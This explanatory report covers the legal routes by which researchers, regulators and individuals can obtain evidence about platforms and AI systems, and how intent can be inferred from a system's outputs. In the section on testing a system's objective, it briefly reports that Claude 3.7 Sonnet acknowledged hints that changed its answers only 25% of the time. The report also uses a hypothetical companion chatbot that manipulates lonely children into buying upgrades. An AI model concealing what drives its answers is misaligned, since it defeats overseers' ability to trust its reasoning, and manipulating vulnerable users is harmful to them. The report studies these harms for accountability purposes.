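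Companies can also use privacy as a pretext for blocking outside research. When Facebook disabled the New York University accounts in 2021, it cited a privacy order from the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection regulator. The Commission replied that its order did not prevent Facebook from making exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest.

Privacy is a strong objection to bulk scraping, but it hardly applies to tests that use matched applications or a chatbot conversation with an invented child, because these tests don't need to collect any real user's data. Lawmakers could protect such tests first, with few conditions, and require security measures and independent ethical review for studies that collect data about real people.

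No country appears to have passed a general safe harbour of this kind in 2025 or 2026. The British scheme for authorised testers is the closest for AI, but it requires permission in advance and covers only prohibited material. In December 2025 Portugal changed its cybercrime law to exempt people who enter computer systems solely to find and report security vulnerabilities, under strict conditions. A letting program that rejects applicants with Turkish names may have no security vulnerability, so the exemption would not protect someone who tests it for discrimination.

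## Laws that make companies hand over data

A safe harbour would protect testers, but it would not show them anything that a company keeps to itself. Several other laws do make companies hand over internal records. These are the main routes in the EU:

| Route | Who may ask | What they can get | What can stop them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Services Act, Article 40(12) | Independent researchers, including those at non-profit groups | Public data from the largest platforms and search engines | The company decides that the applicant doesn't qualify or that the data isn't public |
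| Digital Services Act, Article 40(4) | Vetted researchers at research organisations | Non-public data from the same companies | The regulator rejects the application, or the company lacks the data or shows a serious security or confidentiality risk |
| AI Act, Article 74 | Market surveillance authorities | Documents and training data for high-risk systems, and source code as a last resort | For source code, the authority hasn't tried other means first |
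| AI Act, Article 77 | Public bodies that protect fundamental rights | Documents about high-risk systems | The request falls outside the body's legal mandate |
| AI Act, Articles 91 and 92 | The European Commission | Information about general-purpose models, and access to them | The request goes beyond what the Commission needs to check compliance |
| GDPR, Article 15 | The person concerned | Their own data and an explanation of an automated decision | Trade secrets or other people's rights, weighed case by case |

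### Public data from the largest platforms

Researchers who want public data under Article 40(12) apply directly to the company, according to *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, a page from the Irish regulator Coimisiún na Meán. The company decides whether they meet the legal conditions. *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026) summarises a keynote by the researcher Katrin Weller, who found that application procedures differ widely and that some platforms respond poorly to enquiries. In notes from another talk, Bruns reports that X rejected about three quarters of applications, while TikTok approved about three quarters.

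Approved researchers may still get incomplete data. *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access* (Bekavac and Palmieri, 2026) describes a test of the tools that Meta and TikTok offer researchers. Their team used fake accounts during the 2024 US and 2025 German elections to record every post that Instagram and TikTok showed them, and looked for the same posts in the official tools. Meta's tool left out 49% of the Instagram posts because the accounts behind them had too few followers. Between 18% and 23% of the TikTok posts became unavailable within weeks, often because they had broken TikTok's rules. TikTok's tool also supplied only 32 of the 186 data fields that its website sent to a browser.

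These gaps matter most to someone looking for harm. Suppose a platform shows users 1,000 videos, 100 of them harmful, and then deletes 60 of the harmful ones and 180 of the others. A researcher who uses the official tool a month later will find 40 harmful videos among 760, or about 5%, although 10% of the videos shown to users were harmful.

### Non-public data for vetted researchers

Article 40(4) covers data that never appears on a public page. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) sets out the procedure and lists examples of this data, including what individual users saw, how the platform personalised their recommendations and the results of its tests of new features. Those tests are especially valuable because a platform can randomly assign real users to different versions of its product, which outsiders can't do.

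The researchers must belong to a research organisation, usually a university, but it need not be in the EU. They must be studying systemic risks in the EU, which include discrimination and harm to children, or the measures that platforms take against those risks. The procedure has five steps:

1. The researchers decide what data they need. Platforms must publish catalogues of their data, but researchers can also ask for data that isn't listed.
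2. They apply through an online portal to a digital services coordinator, the national regulator for the Act. They can use the coordinator in their own country or the one where the platform has its EU base, but the second always makes the decision. For most of the platforms, that is Ireland's Coimisiún na Meán.
3. The coordinator checks the researchers' affiliation, funding, independence from commercial interests and data security, and whether the project really needs the data. This normally takes up to 80 working days.
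4. If the coordinator approves the application, it sends the platform a "reasoned request" that specifies the data and how the researchers will access it. For sensitive data, they may have to work in a secure computer system and leave the data there.
5. The platform has 15 days to ask for changes. It can argue that it doesn't have the data, or that access would create significant risks to security or confidential information, such as trade secrets. It must suggest an alternative, and the coordinator decides.

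Under the Commission's regulation, a platform can't refuse to hand over data simply because the data is commercially valuable, but commercial concerns may justify stricter security.

This route opened in late October 2025. Coordinators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026 (European Commission, *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers*, 2026). A Commission official said at the time that no researcher had yet obtained any data (Brandstätter, *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review*, 2026). In mid-September, Weller said that coordinators still hadn't approved any applications.

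In *If at first you don't succeed*, Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) describe the rejection of their team's application, which was one of the first. They wanted TikTok data to study paid political content around Romania's 2024 presidential election, and applied through the Dutch coordinator on the day the portal opened. Almost four months later, the Irish coordinator rejected the application because it failed five of seven criteria. The researchers worked full-time at Dutch universities, but their proof of this wasn't in an official language of the Irish authority. They also hadn't sufficiently justified the data and time period they requested.

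Goanta and Iamnitchi prepared their application as they would a grant proposal, but they now advise researchers to treat the process as a legal procedure and to involve their university's lawyers and security staff from the start. Strict checks are reasonable for data about what millions of people watched, but they favour large universities that have such staff. The procedure is also too slow for a sudden problem. Someone who applied when Grok began posting large numbers of sexualised images on X would have waited until about May for a decision.

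The Digital Services Act now applies to at least one major chatbot. The Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine on 31 August 2026, which put it under the Act's strictest rules, according to Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* (2026). OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply. Researchers may then be able to request data about how ChatGPT treats real teenagers, although OpenAI could argue that the designation doesn't cover conversations without a web search.

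### Decisions against platforms

The coordinators judge applications, but the Commission enforces the platforms' duty to provide data. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million, including €40 million for obstructing researchers. According to Bekavac and Palmieri, X had defined eligible researchers too narrowly, reviewed applications badly, set low limits on data and forbidden independent scraping.

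In July 2026 the Commission accepted X's plan to correct these failures, although the board of national coordinators had judged it insufficient, according to the European Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026). X promised faster decisions, free access and new terms that don't forbid eligible researchers to scrape public data. It has until about mid-January 2027 to carry out the plan and must then submit an independent audit. The new terms will remove the threat of a contract claim, but X could still use technical barriers to block researchers' programs. Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case* reports that X is also challenging the fine in court, with the US government's support.

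Researchers can sometimes get data through the courts without waiting for the Commission. In February 2026 a Berlin appeals court ordered X to give the non-profit Democracy Reporting International access to public data about Hungary's election.

The cases against Meta and TikTok are less advanced. In October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that both companies made it too hard for researchers to get public data. TikTok replied that looser safeguards could conflict with the GDPR, according to Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA*. On 30 November 2026 the Commission made promises by Meta legally binding, but the European Commission's *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content* mentions only users' reports and complaints. By early December the Commission had apparently not made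 a final decision on either company's treatment of researchers.

### What authorities can demand under the AI Act

The AI Act covers far more companies than Article 40 of the Digital Services Act, but an outsider's main tool under it is a complaint. Under Article 85 of the AI Act, the market surveillance authority must take complaints into account, but it doesn't have to open an investigation or show the complainant what it finds.

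An authority that does investigate has much stronger tools than an outsider. The EU's 2019 regulation on market surveillance, which also applies to AI systems, lets the authority demand documents and data, inspect premises without notice and buy products under a false identity. It can therefore repeat an outsider's test with a fake account and then demand records of what happened inside the system.

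Article 74 of the AI Act adds powers over high-risk systems, such as software that sorts CVs. The provider must give the authority full access to its documentation and the data it used to train and test the system. The authority can demand source code only if it needs the code to check whether the system meets the high-risk requirements, and only after other tests and documents have proved insufficient. A companion app suspected of manipulation may not be a high-risk system, so the authority would have to rely mainly on its general powers.

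Article 77 lets public bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, obtain the documentation that the Act requires for high-risk systems if they need it for their work. If that isn't enough to show whether a system has breached equality law, they can ask the market surveillance authority to organise a technical test. The Commission's 2025 proposal for amending the Act would have sent their requests for documents through that authority too.

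An equality body that receives a paired-tester audit of CV-sorting software could use Article 77 to ask for the provider's bias tests. It may have to wait, because the duties for such systems don't apply until December 2027 and a provider may not have written the documents before then.

The Commission has separate powers over general-purpose models, the large models that companies use to build many different products. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, evaluate a model and restrict its sale. It can fine a company up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, notes that refusing an information request is enough to incur a fine. An evaluation might show that a model readily manipulates lonely users, but the Commission would also need to examine a companion app built on it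 to find out what instructions the app's maker had added.

### Why independent researchers have no such right

The AI Act has no equivalent of Article 40 of the Digital Services Act. *Addressing the Regulatory Gap* (Hartmann, Laranjeira de Pereira and colleagues, 2024) argues that the AI Act therefore relies too much on companies' assessments of their own products. It calls for giving researchers, journalists and civil society groups access to data and models, at least for high-risk systems.

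The case for the Act's approach is that it works like other product-safety laws, in which public authorities inspect products and keep companies' secrets. The Act also covers many small firms that couldn't handle frequent requests from researchers, while Article 40 binds only 28 very large services. Each additional person with access to a model or its training data increases the risk of a leak.

These are good reasons to restrict access to source code and training data, but much weaker reasons to withhold simple statistics that reveal little about how a program works, such as the shares of men and women a hiring program rejects. Relying on authorities also assumes that they are ready to act, and many governments were late to name them.

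Freedom-of-information law can partly fill the gap when the deployer is a public body. The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports used freedom-of-information requests to obtain the model, and its training data, that the city of Rotterdam had used to select welfare recipients for fraud investigations. For the analysis it published in 2023, reporters could change one trait at a time and see how the risk score changed, without having to invent claimants.

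### A person's right to an explanation

Someone rejected by a program doesn't have to be a researcher to ask for data. Article 15 of the GDPR entitles people to a free copy of their personal data, normally within a month. If a company made a significant decision about them solely by automated means, it must also give them "meaningful information about the logic involved".

The Court of Justice explained what people can learn about automated credit checks in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian woman a contract that cost about €10 a month because Dun & Bradstreet, using an automated credit check, had found her finances too weak. The court held that she was entitled to learn which of her data Dun & Bradstreet had used and how, in terms she could understand. Telling her how different data about her would have changed the result might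 be enough, but a mathematical formula or a long description of every step would not.

Dun & Bradstreet had argued that its method was a trade secret. The court held that a company that argues this must show the disputed information to a court or data protection authority, which then weighs the secret against the person's right of access. National law can't exclude trade secrets from that right altogether.

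A company can try to avoid the duty by having an employee approve each decision. The court had already limited this tactic in the 2023 *SCHUFA* case by treating a credit score as an automated decision in itself because lenders relied heavily on it. Article 86 of the AI Act goes further by giving people a right to an explanation when a company bases a significant decision on a high-risk system, even if a human made the final choice. Companies may argue that this right has little effect until the postponed rules on high-risk systems apply.

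An explanation is most useful if somebody can test it. Suppose a lender tells a rejected applicant that she would have qualified with two more years at her current address. If the lender's website offers instant quotes, a tester can change only that answer and check whether the result changes. But one person's explanation doesn't show how the lender treats anyone else. Even a hundred explanations may not reveal discrimination, because few lenders in Europe record an applicant's race.

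EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to write into national law a directive that strengthens the rights of platform workers such as couriers and drivers. The directive lets workers and their representatives obtain information about the automated systems that supervise them. Workers can also demand an explanation when such a system supports a decision about them, and written reasons if the platform suspends their account or refuses to pay them.

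Another reform could weaken the right of access. In November 2025 the Commission proposed letting companies refuse a request, or charge for it, if the person abuses the right for purposes other than protecting their data. The Court of Justice had held in 2023 that a patient could demand his dental records even if he wanted them for a lawsuit. Under the proposal, Uber might call it abuse when drivers pool their records to investigate their pay. The proposal would also make it easier to use automated decisions for contracts. Parliament and the Council adopted the package's changes to the AI Act in July 2026, but do not appear to have adopted these GDPR changes by early December.

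### The United Kingdom and the United States

British law gives the regulator, Ofcom, strong powers but so far gives researchers few. Under section 100 of the Online Safety Act 2023, Ofcom can require companies to provide the information it needs for its online safety work. In February 2026 it asked Meta, TikTok and X for detailed figures on content moderation, including how many users had seen harmful content. The Straits Times' *Meta, TikTok, X lose legal challenge against British watchdog* (2026) reports that the High Court rejected the companies' challenge on 30 October. Law360's *Meta, X, TikTok Lose Fight Over Ofcom Data Demands* reports that they failed to show the requests were disproportionately burdensome.

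Those figures go to Ofcom, not to the public. A 2025 law allows ministers to create a scheme to give researchers access to data, but they do not appear to have done so. In *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*, Boutopoulou (2026) argues that without such a scheme, nobody independent can establish whether new protections for children work. Individuals can still request their own data, as Uber's drivers did. Since February 2026, British law has allowed companies to make more kinds of decision automatically, but companies must tell people about significant automated decisions and let them contest the result before a human.

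The United States has no federal equivalent of Article 40 or of the GDPR's right of access. Lenders must give rejected applicants specific reasons, even if an algorithm made the decision. Otherwise, the usual way to obtain a company's records is to sue and request them in discovery, the stage before trial when each side must disclose relevant evidence. Derek Mobley sued Workday, alleging that its hiring software discriminated against him, and in 2025 a judge ordered the company to list the customers that used certain AI features, which no outside test could have revealed.

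Federal agencies can also demand records. But in September 2025 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces federal laws against workplace discrimination, stopped investigating complaints based only on disparate impact. Someone who suspects that a neutral hiring rule excludes older applicants can still sue, but can no longer expect the agency to collect the evidence.

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, requires employers that use software to screen candidates to commission an independent bias audit every year and publish a summary. The auditor calculates each group's disparate impact ratio relative to the most successful group. The law sets no minimum ratio, although a low one could support a lawsuit under other laws.

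Few employers have published these audits. Lucas Wright and colleagues examined 391 employers in 2024 and found only 18 audit reports. The other 373 did not necessarily break the law, because the law covers only software that largely determines a decision, and each employer judges for itself whether its software does. In 2025 the state comptroller reviewed 32 companies that the city had already checked. The city had found one breach, and the comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible ones.

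Colorado passed a broader law in 2024 that would have required companies to assess high-risk AI systems for discrimination. The state postponed it, then replaced it in May 2026 with a narrower law that takes effect on 1 January 2027. People who receive an adverse decision in areas such as work, housing and lending will be able to get an explanation, correct wrong data and ask for a human review. The new law drops the general duty to assess systems for discrimination, so it will help individuals more than it helps anyone trying to measure how a system treats groups.

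### How outside findings and compelled data work together

An outside finding helps justify a demand for data. Vetted researchers must show that they need the data they request, and a regulator can defend a narrow request more easily than a general search. Panigutti and colleagues describe a similar sequence in research, where a study that uncovers a risk often prepares the way for one that measures it.

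Suppose researchers run 40 fake teenage accounts on a large video platform. The 20 that like a dieting video then see an average of 12 harmful videos an hour, while the other 20 see three. The researchers can now request specific data under Article 40(4), such as the viewing histories of a random sample of real teenagers in the same weeks and the results of any experiments with the recommendation system.

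The histories might show that real teenagers who liked a dieting video saw four harmful videos an hour, and that others saw one. The fake accounts would then have overstated the amount of harmful content threefold, but correctly shown that the first group saw four times as much as the second. The histories alone could not separate the system's influence from that of the teenagers' own searches. If the platform had once switched off personalised recommendations for a random 1% of teenagers, the results of that experiment could show how much influence the system had.

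In a similar investigation, Italian inspectors examined Foodinho's servers after receiving a report about its couriers' app. The evidence supported the researchers' finding about location but weakened their suspicion of a secret performance score.

Outsiders should also test the data a company hands over. In 2021 Facebook admitted that a dataset it had given to researchers left out about half of its American users. Fabio Giglietto, an Italian researcher, had noticed that the figures didn't match a report Facebook had published. A tester who has kept complete records from fake accounts or volunteers can do a similar check by asking the company for its records of those accounts and comparing them with their own.

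## What outputs can show about intent

Records a company has to hand over may include an email from a manager explaining why the company built a system a certain way. Most outsiders never see such an email, so if the law requires intent, they have to infer it from outputs.

### Intent under Article 5

The bans on manipulation and exploitation cover practices with "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting behaviour, so the European Commission's guidelines treat intent to distort it as sufficient but not necessary.

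The ban on manipulation also contains the word "purposefully", which the guidelines apply to the technique rather than to a person's intent. A technique qualifies if it is designed to undermine people's free choice or "objectively" aims to do so. A system may learn such techniques from examples in its training data, or because manipulative answers earned high ratings during training. The ban can then apply even though no human intended the manipulation. It also doesn't require that anyone intended harm. On this reading, the mother in the companion-app example doesn't have to prove that the company told its chatbot to claim to be lonely.

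The guidelines exempt "merely incidental" manipulation if the company took appropriate measures against any significant harm that was reasonably likely. They set no threshold for how often incidental manipulation can occur, but frequency is the obvious evidence. An app that pleads with users after two goodbyes in a thousand could plausibly rely on the exemption, while one that does so after 370 in a thousand would have difficulty. An outsider can measure the frequency and show that precautions failed, but usually can't see what the precautions were.

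Under the guidelines, it also matters whether the company could reasonably have foreseen the harm. One of their examples is a well-being chatbot that urges people to exercise without rest or water. The ban can apply even if the company wanted to improve users' health, because some users will predictably follow the advice. The company would not be responsible for depression caused by events in a user's life that it could not have known about. From outside, foreseeability is easier to prove than purpose, because published research, news reports and earlier complaints show what a company could have expected.

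Under the guidelines, a system that puts poor people at a disadvantage because of biased training data does not automatically exploit them. But the company should be treated as exploiting them if it knows that the system discriminates unlawfully and is likely to cause significant harm, and doesn't correct it.

The guidelines are not binding, so a company could still argue in court that "purposefully" refers to a person's purpose. Intent also affects the penalty, because under Article 99 of the Act, authorities setting a fine must consider whether the infringement was intentional or negligent.

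### Motive in discrimination law

Direct discrimination in EU law does not require a discriminatory motive. In the *Dekker* case of 1990, a Dutch training centre had refused to hire a pregnant woman, although she was the best candidate, because its insurer would not cover the cost of her absence. The Court of Justice held that this was still direct sex discrimination and that the woman did not have to prove fault. By the same logic, a letting agency's program that rejects applicants because they are Turkish discriminates directly, even if the agency only wants tenants who pay on time.

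Disparate treatment in US law requires intent, but not hostility. In *Automobile Workers v. Johnson Controls* (1991), a battery maker had barred fertile women from jobs that exposed them to lead, to protect any children they might have. The Supreme Court held that the policy was intentional discrimination despite the company's benign motive.

An employer or government can know that a rule harms a group without intending to discriminate. Massachusetts once gave military veterans priority for state jobs, and more than 98% of veterans there were men. The Supreme Court upheld the law in *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979), ruling that a discriminatory purpose means acting "because of" the effect on a group, not merely "in spite of" it. *Feeney* was a constitutional case, but courts have drawn the same distinction in employment cases. A company that keeps using a hiring program after learning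 that it rejects Black applicants more often than others may therefore lack discriminatory intent.

*Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (Cen, Karthik and colleagues, 2025) notes that American lawyers usually bring cases about automated decisions as disparate-impact claims, because it is hard to attribute intent to an algorithm. In 2024, the judge in Derek Mobley's suit against Workday dismissed the claim of intentional discrimination but allowed the disparate-impact claim to continue.

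### The US retreat from disparate impact

A disparate-impact claim under Title VII, the main federal law on employment discrimination, requires no proof of intent. The claimant must first show that a particular practice causes a disparity. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If the employer succeeds, the claimant can still win by showing that the employer refused an equally effective alternative with less impact.

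The federal government has largely stopped bringing disparate-impact cases. In April 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to "deprioritize" enforcing any law to the extent that it includes disparate-impact liability (Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program). That September, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission stopped investigating disparate-impact charges and told its staff to close all those pending, according to Dorsey & Whitney (2025). Its enforcement plan of June 2026 formally puts intentional discrimination first, the National Law Review reports. In the autumn, the agency submitted a proposal to withdraw its disparate-impact guidelines for White House review (Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*).

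The same change has reached lending and housing. *12 CFR Part 1002*, from the federal consumer finance regulator (CFPB), records a rule stating that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not recognise disparate-impact liability. Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* gives the rule's start date as 21 July 2026 and notes that most of the roughly 64,500 public comments opposed it. Lehman's *What HUD's Disparate Impact Proposal Means for Housing Justice* (2026) describes the housing department's January 2026 proposal to drop its own disparate-impact test and leave the matter to the courts. The department does not appear to have issued a final rule by early December.

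In December 2025 the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its rules for organisations that receive federal money. Four other departments did the same in the summer of 2026: Transportation (Claims Journal's *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds 'Disparate Impact' Civil Rights Regulation* (2026)), Labor (HR Dive (2026)), Education (ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026)) and Health (LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations*). The Federal Trade Commission stopped pursuing disparate impact cases in August (Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*).

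The government's fullest legal argument is the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a Justice Department opinion of 9 June. It accepts disparities only as a way to "smoke out" intentional discrimination. In its view, an employer need only show that a practice rationally serves a valid business purpose, and aptitude tests and background checks are presumed to be job-related. The opinion argues that liability for effects alone pushes employers to make race-based decisions. Its main example is New Haven's fire department, which threw out the results of a promotion exam after White firefighters outscored others. The Supreme Court ruled against the city in 2009.

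That is a real danger, but the opinion's remedy would remove disparate impact, the legal theory best suited to challenging biased software. A hiring program can learn to reject Black applicants without anyone wanting it to, and the employer could probably show that the program serves some business purpose. HR Dive quotes a former administrative judge at the employment commission as saying that the president's order broke federal law and that disparate impact featured in most of the discrimination cases the agency pursued.

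The opinion did not amend Title VII or end private and state-law claims, according to National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026). In September 2026, 14 state attorneys general said they would keep enforcing federal and state civil rights protections (NFHA, 2026). But private individuals can't sue over disparate impact under Title VI, which covers race discrimination in federally funded programmes, so the federal retreat leaves a much larger gap there.

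The third step of a Title VII claim is especially hard for outsiders, because they may have to show that a fairer hiring model would work as well. Cen and colleagues propose a way to show this without building such a model. The claimant trains as few as seven small models on a sample of the company's data to estimate how well a large model could perform at each level of fairness. If the company's model is less fair than a model with the same performance could be, a better alternative exists. The team has tested this method only on synthetic data, and the company would still have to supply the sample and the size of its model.

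An outside group that finds only a statistical gap therefore needs a private claimant or a sympathetic state government to pursue the case. To interest a federal agency, the group now needs evidence that somebody treated people differently on purpose.

### Four things people call intent

Arguments about whether a company "meant" to do something often mix up four questions. The table applies each of them to the companion app.

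| Kind of intent | Example | Where it matters |
|---|---|---|
| A person's purpose | A manager wants lonely children to buy upgrades | US disparate treatment; the size of a fine under the AI Act |
| Knowledge of harm | Staff learn that children are spending heavily and change nothing | Foreseeability and precautions under Article 5 |
| A design choice | The chatbot's instructions tell it to express sadness before offering an upgrade | Techniques "designed" to manipulate; rules that openly use race or sex |
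| An objective of the system | Training rewarded sales, and the chatbot learned that pleading produces them | Article 5, as the Commission interprets it |

A company can have one kind of intent without the others. An engineer may write the instruction about sadness for adult users without thinking of children. A safety team may know about the harm while the managers who could stop it are unaware. A chatbot may learn to plead even though its written instructions forbid it.

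Outputs are the best evidence of a system's design choices and objectives, because both leave regular patterns. They are weaker evidence of the purpose and knowledge of the people behind the system, since a chat log doesn't record what those people thought. The company's advertising may help show its purpose, but according to the European Commission's guidelines, a manipulative objective usually differs from the purpose for which a company offers its system, and often doesn't appear in its sales material or instructions.

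### A formal test of a system's objective

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues, 2024) defines intention in a way that researchers can apply to software. Roughly, a system intends an outcome if the outcome is its reason for acting. The test is to imagine that the outcome was guaranteed whatever the system did. If some other action would then serve the system's goal at least as well, the outcome was the reason for the original action.

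Suppose the companion app's training rewards money, and a plea to stay after a goodbye brings in an average of £1.00 in purchases. A polite farewell brings in £0.40, plus £0.10 of future income because fewer annoyed users delete the app. The plea scores 1.00 and the farewell 0.50, so the app pleads. If the user would spend £1.00 either way, the farewell would score 1.10 and training would favour it instead. The purchases were therefore an intended outcome of the plea.

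The same test applies to a child's distress. Suppose the child would be equally upset after either message. If the child would still buy more after the plea, the plea keeps its higher score, 1.00 against 0.50, so the distress was a side effect. If the child buys the upgrade because of the distress, guaranteeing the distress also guarantees the purchases. The farewell then scores higher, so the distress was an intended means of making the sale. This distinction suits Article 5 well, because manipulation usually means distorting someone's behaviour to get something else.

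An outsider can try a rough version of this test by having half the fake accounts buy the upgrade before saying goodbye. If the app pleads only with accounts that haven't paid, the pleading is probably meant to sell the upgrade. If it pleads equally with both groups, the pleading may be meant to keep people online, or the app may be imitating clingy characters from its training data with no further aim.

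The main legal objection is that courts should not look for intentions in software at all. Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argue in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents without Intentions* (2024) that the law should judge AI systems by objective standards and hold the people and companies behind them responsible. Otherwise a company might escape liability because its program had no intentions, or blame the program for intentions the company didn't share. The formal test also depends on which outcomes and alternative actions the analyst includes, and it assumes that the system acts to achieve a goal.

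This objection is strong for disparate treatment, which depends on what an employer intended, but weaker for Article 5 because, under the guidelines, the objective can be one that the system itself pursues. The test can then be evidence of that objective without implying that the software is to blame.

Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, and Cen and colleagues note that this has led some people to consider disparate-treatment claims against AI systems. If an app displayed the sentence "This user is a child, so loneliness will work", that would be strong evidence, but the absence of such a sentence would prove little. In a 2025 experiment, researchers at Anthropic slipped hints into questions. When a hint changed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answer, the model mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only 25% of the time.

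### From a difference to a purpose

An investigator who has only outputs can build a case about intent by ruling out innocent explanations one at a time. In the companion-app example, the case might begin with chat logs in which children receive more emotional sales pitches than adults do. Chance or the donors' different habits could explain this difference. For example, children may talk to the app more about being lonely.

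A test with fake accounts that differ only in their stated age rules out those explanations. But if the test signals age through browsing history or vocabulary, the system may be reacting to a proxy, a feature that tends to go with age, such as being online straight after school. A proxy is not always a good defence, because the guidelines treat targeting by a close proxy, such as a postcode, much like targeting the protected trait itself.

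An ordinary business reason may still explain the difference. Perhaps new users see more offers, and most of the children are new. The tester can check this by giving every account the same sign-up date and subscription and seeing whether the difference remains. Imana and colleagues did something similar for Facebook by pairing ads for jobs with the same qualifications. Asking the company for its explanation before running this test makes it harder for the company to change that explanation afterwards.

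Even if no such reason explains the difference, the app may be pressuring children more because they are likely to buy. To separate vulnerability from spending power, the tester can vary both the user's age and whether the user mentions having money. Suppose the app pressures 20% of adults who don't mention money and 40% of adults who say they have just been given some. If the figures for children are also 20% and 40%, the app is responding to money rather than age. If they are 35% and 55%, being a child adds 15 percentage points in both cases. This would be good evidence that the system makes use of youth, which is the central element of exploitation.

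Such a pattern in the outputs would still not show that any person chose it. A program that optimises for sales or clicks can learn that children give in more easily, just as it learns that people buy umbrellas when it rains. The lack of proof that a person chose the pattern may not matter under Article 5, where the effect or the system's own objective is enough, but it could decide a US disparate treatment case.

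A warning can help show what the company knew. The tester sends the company the transcripts, keeps proof of delivery, waits a reasonable time and runs the same test again. If the app behaves as before, the company can no longer say that it didn't know. Publicity can have the same effect. Grok continued to produce sexualised images of real people after X announced restrictions, so X knew about the problem by then. But the announcement also suggests that X had tried to do something about it, and some faults are hard to fix.

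Bayes' rule shows why persistence is better evidence of knowledge than of purpose. Suppose an investigator thinks there is a one-in-five chance that managers chose the tactic deliberately, which is odds of 1 to 4. A company that chose it would have a 90% chance of keeping it after a warning. A company that had not chosen it would have a 30% chance of failing to remove it, through neglect or technical difficulty. Persistence is three times as likely in the first case, so the odds rise to 3 to 4:

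3 / (3 + 4) ≈ 43%

It is now much more plausible that the company used the tactic deliberately, but still less likely than not. By contrast, the earlier finding that age caused the difference barely changes these odds, because a deliberate tactic and an accidental one would both produce it. An investigator needs evidence that is more likely under one explanation than the other. For example, if the company fixed a fault in its payment page within two days but left the reported sales pitches unchanged for six months, technical difficulty becomes a less convincing excuse.

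Internal records can settle the question much faster, which is why Meta's own documents mattered so much in New Mexico's case.

### The burden shift in Europe

Under European equality law, claimants often do not need to prove what happened inside a company, because the burden of proof shifts to the company once they establish facts from which a court may presume discrimination. Article 8 of the Racial Equality Directive contains this rule for race, and the directives on sex, religion, disability, age and sexual orientation contain similar ones.

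In *CHEZ* (2015), a Bulgarian electricity company had installed meters six or seven metres above the ground in a district where most residents were Roma. Elsewhere it put them at about 1.7 metres, where customers could read them. The company said it did this to prevent tampering. The Court of Justice held that, in deciding whether to presume direct discrimination, the national court could consider that the practice covered a whole district known as Roma, that the company had reportedly said in other proceedings that Roma did most of the tampering, and that it had not produced evidence of the tampering it alleged. If the court did presume discrimination, the company would have to prove that it had acted solely for reasons unrelated to ethnic origin.

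The case did not depend on a written admission by a manager of disliking Roma. It also shows that a rule based on an address can amount to direct discrimination if the company adopted it because of who lives there. This matters for algorithms, which often use postcodes.

Two other decisions help people who face an opaque system. In *Danfoss* (1989), women at a Danish company earned less on average than men, and employees could not tell how the company had calculated their pay. The Court of Justice held that the employer had to prove that its pay system did not discriminate. In *Meister* (2012), a rejected job applicant wanted to know whom the company had hired instead. The Court held that she had no right to the information, but that a national court could consider the company's refusal to disclose anything when deciding whether to presume discrimination.

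An outsider can combine these rules by using a paired-tester audit to show a difference in treatment, then asking the company in writing to explain it. If the company doesn't answer, its silence is a further fact against it. A company that can't explain its own software is in a difficult position, because it has to prove what the software did not do. The Dutch decision against Meta also rested on shifting the burden of proof to the company.

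The burden of proof shifts only after claimants prove the underlying facts, so a company can challenge a small or badly designed audit before it has to explain anything. The burden doesn't shift in criminal cases, such as prosecutions under the French penal article that allows testing evidence.

Article 5 of the AI Act does not shift the burden of proof, so an authority has to prove each condition. A parent seeking compensation may have another route under the EU's new directive on defective products, which covers software put on the market after 9 December 2026. A court can presume that a product was defective if technical complexity makes the defect excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that a defect is likely. The directive covers medically recognised psychological injury as well as physical harm.

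### The McDonnell Douglas test in the United States

American courts can also infer intent without a confession. In *McDonnell Douglas v. Green* (1973), an aircraft maker had laid off Percy Green, a Black mechanic and civil rights activist. It later advertised for mechanics but rejected him, citing his part in an illegal protest that had blocked roads to its factory. The Supreme Court set out three steps for such cases:

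1. The claimant shows that he belongs to a racial minority, applied for a job he was qualified for, and was rejected, and that the employer kept looking for people with his qualifications. Courts have since adapted these conditions to other traits and settings, including housing.
2. The employer gives a legitimate reason for the rejection. It must produce some evidence but does not have to persuade the court that the reason is true.
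3. The claimant shows that the reason is a pretext, meaning that it was not the real one.

The court suggested that Green could prove pretext by showing that the company had kept or rehired White workers who had done something equally serious. A matched test creates this kind of comparison. Suppose an employer says that its software rejected a Black applicant because he had no forklift certificate. Testers send 100 pairs of applications, none of which includes the certificate. In 24 pairs only the applicant with a White name gets an interview, and in six pairs only the applicant with a Black name does. McNemar's test gives (24 − 6)² / 30 = 10.8, and a p-value of about 0.001. The missing certificate can't explain the gap, because none of the applications included one.

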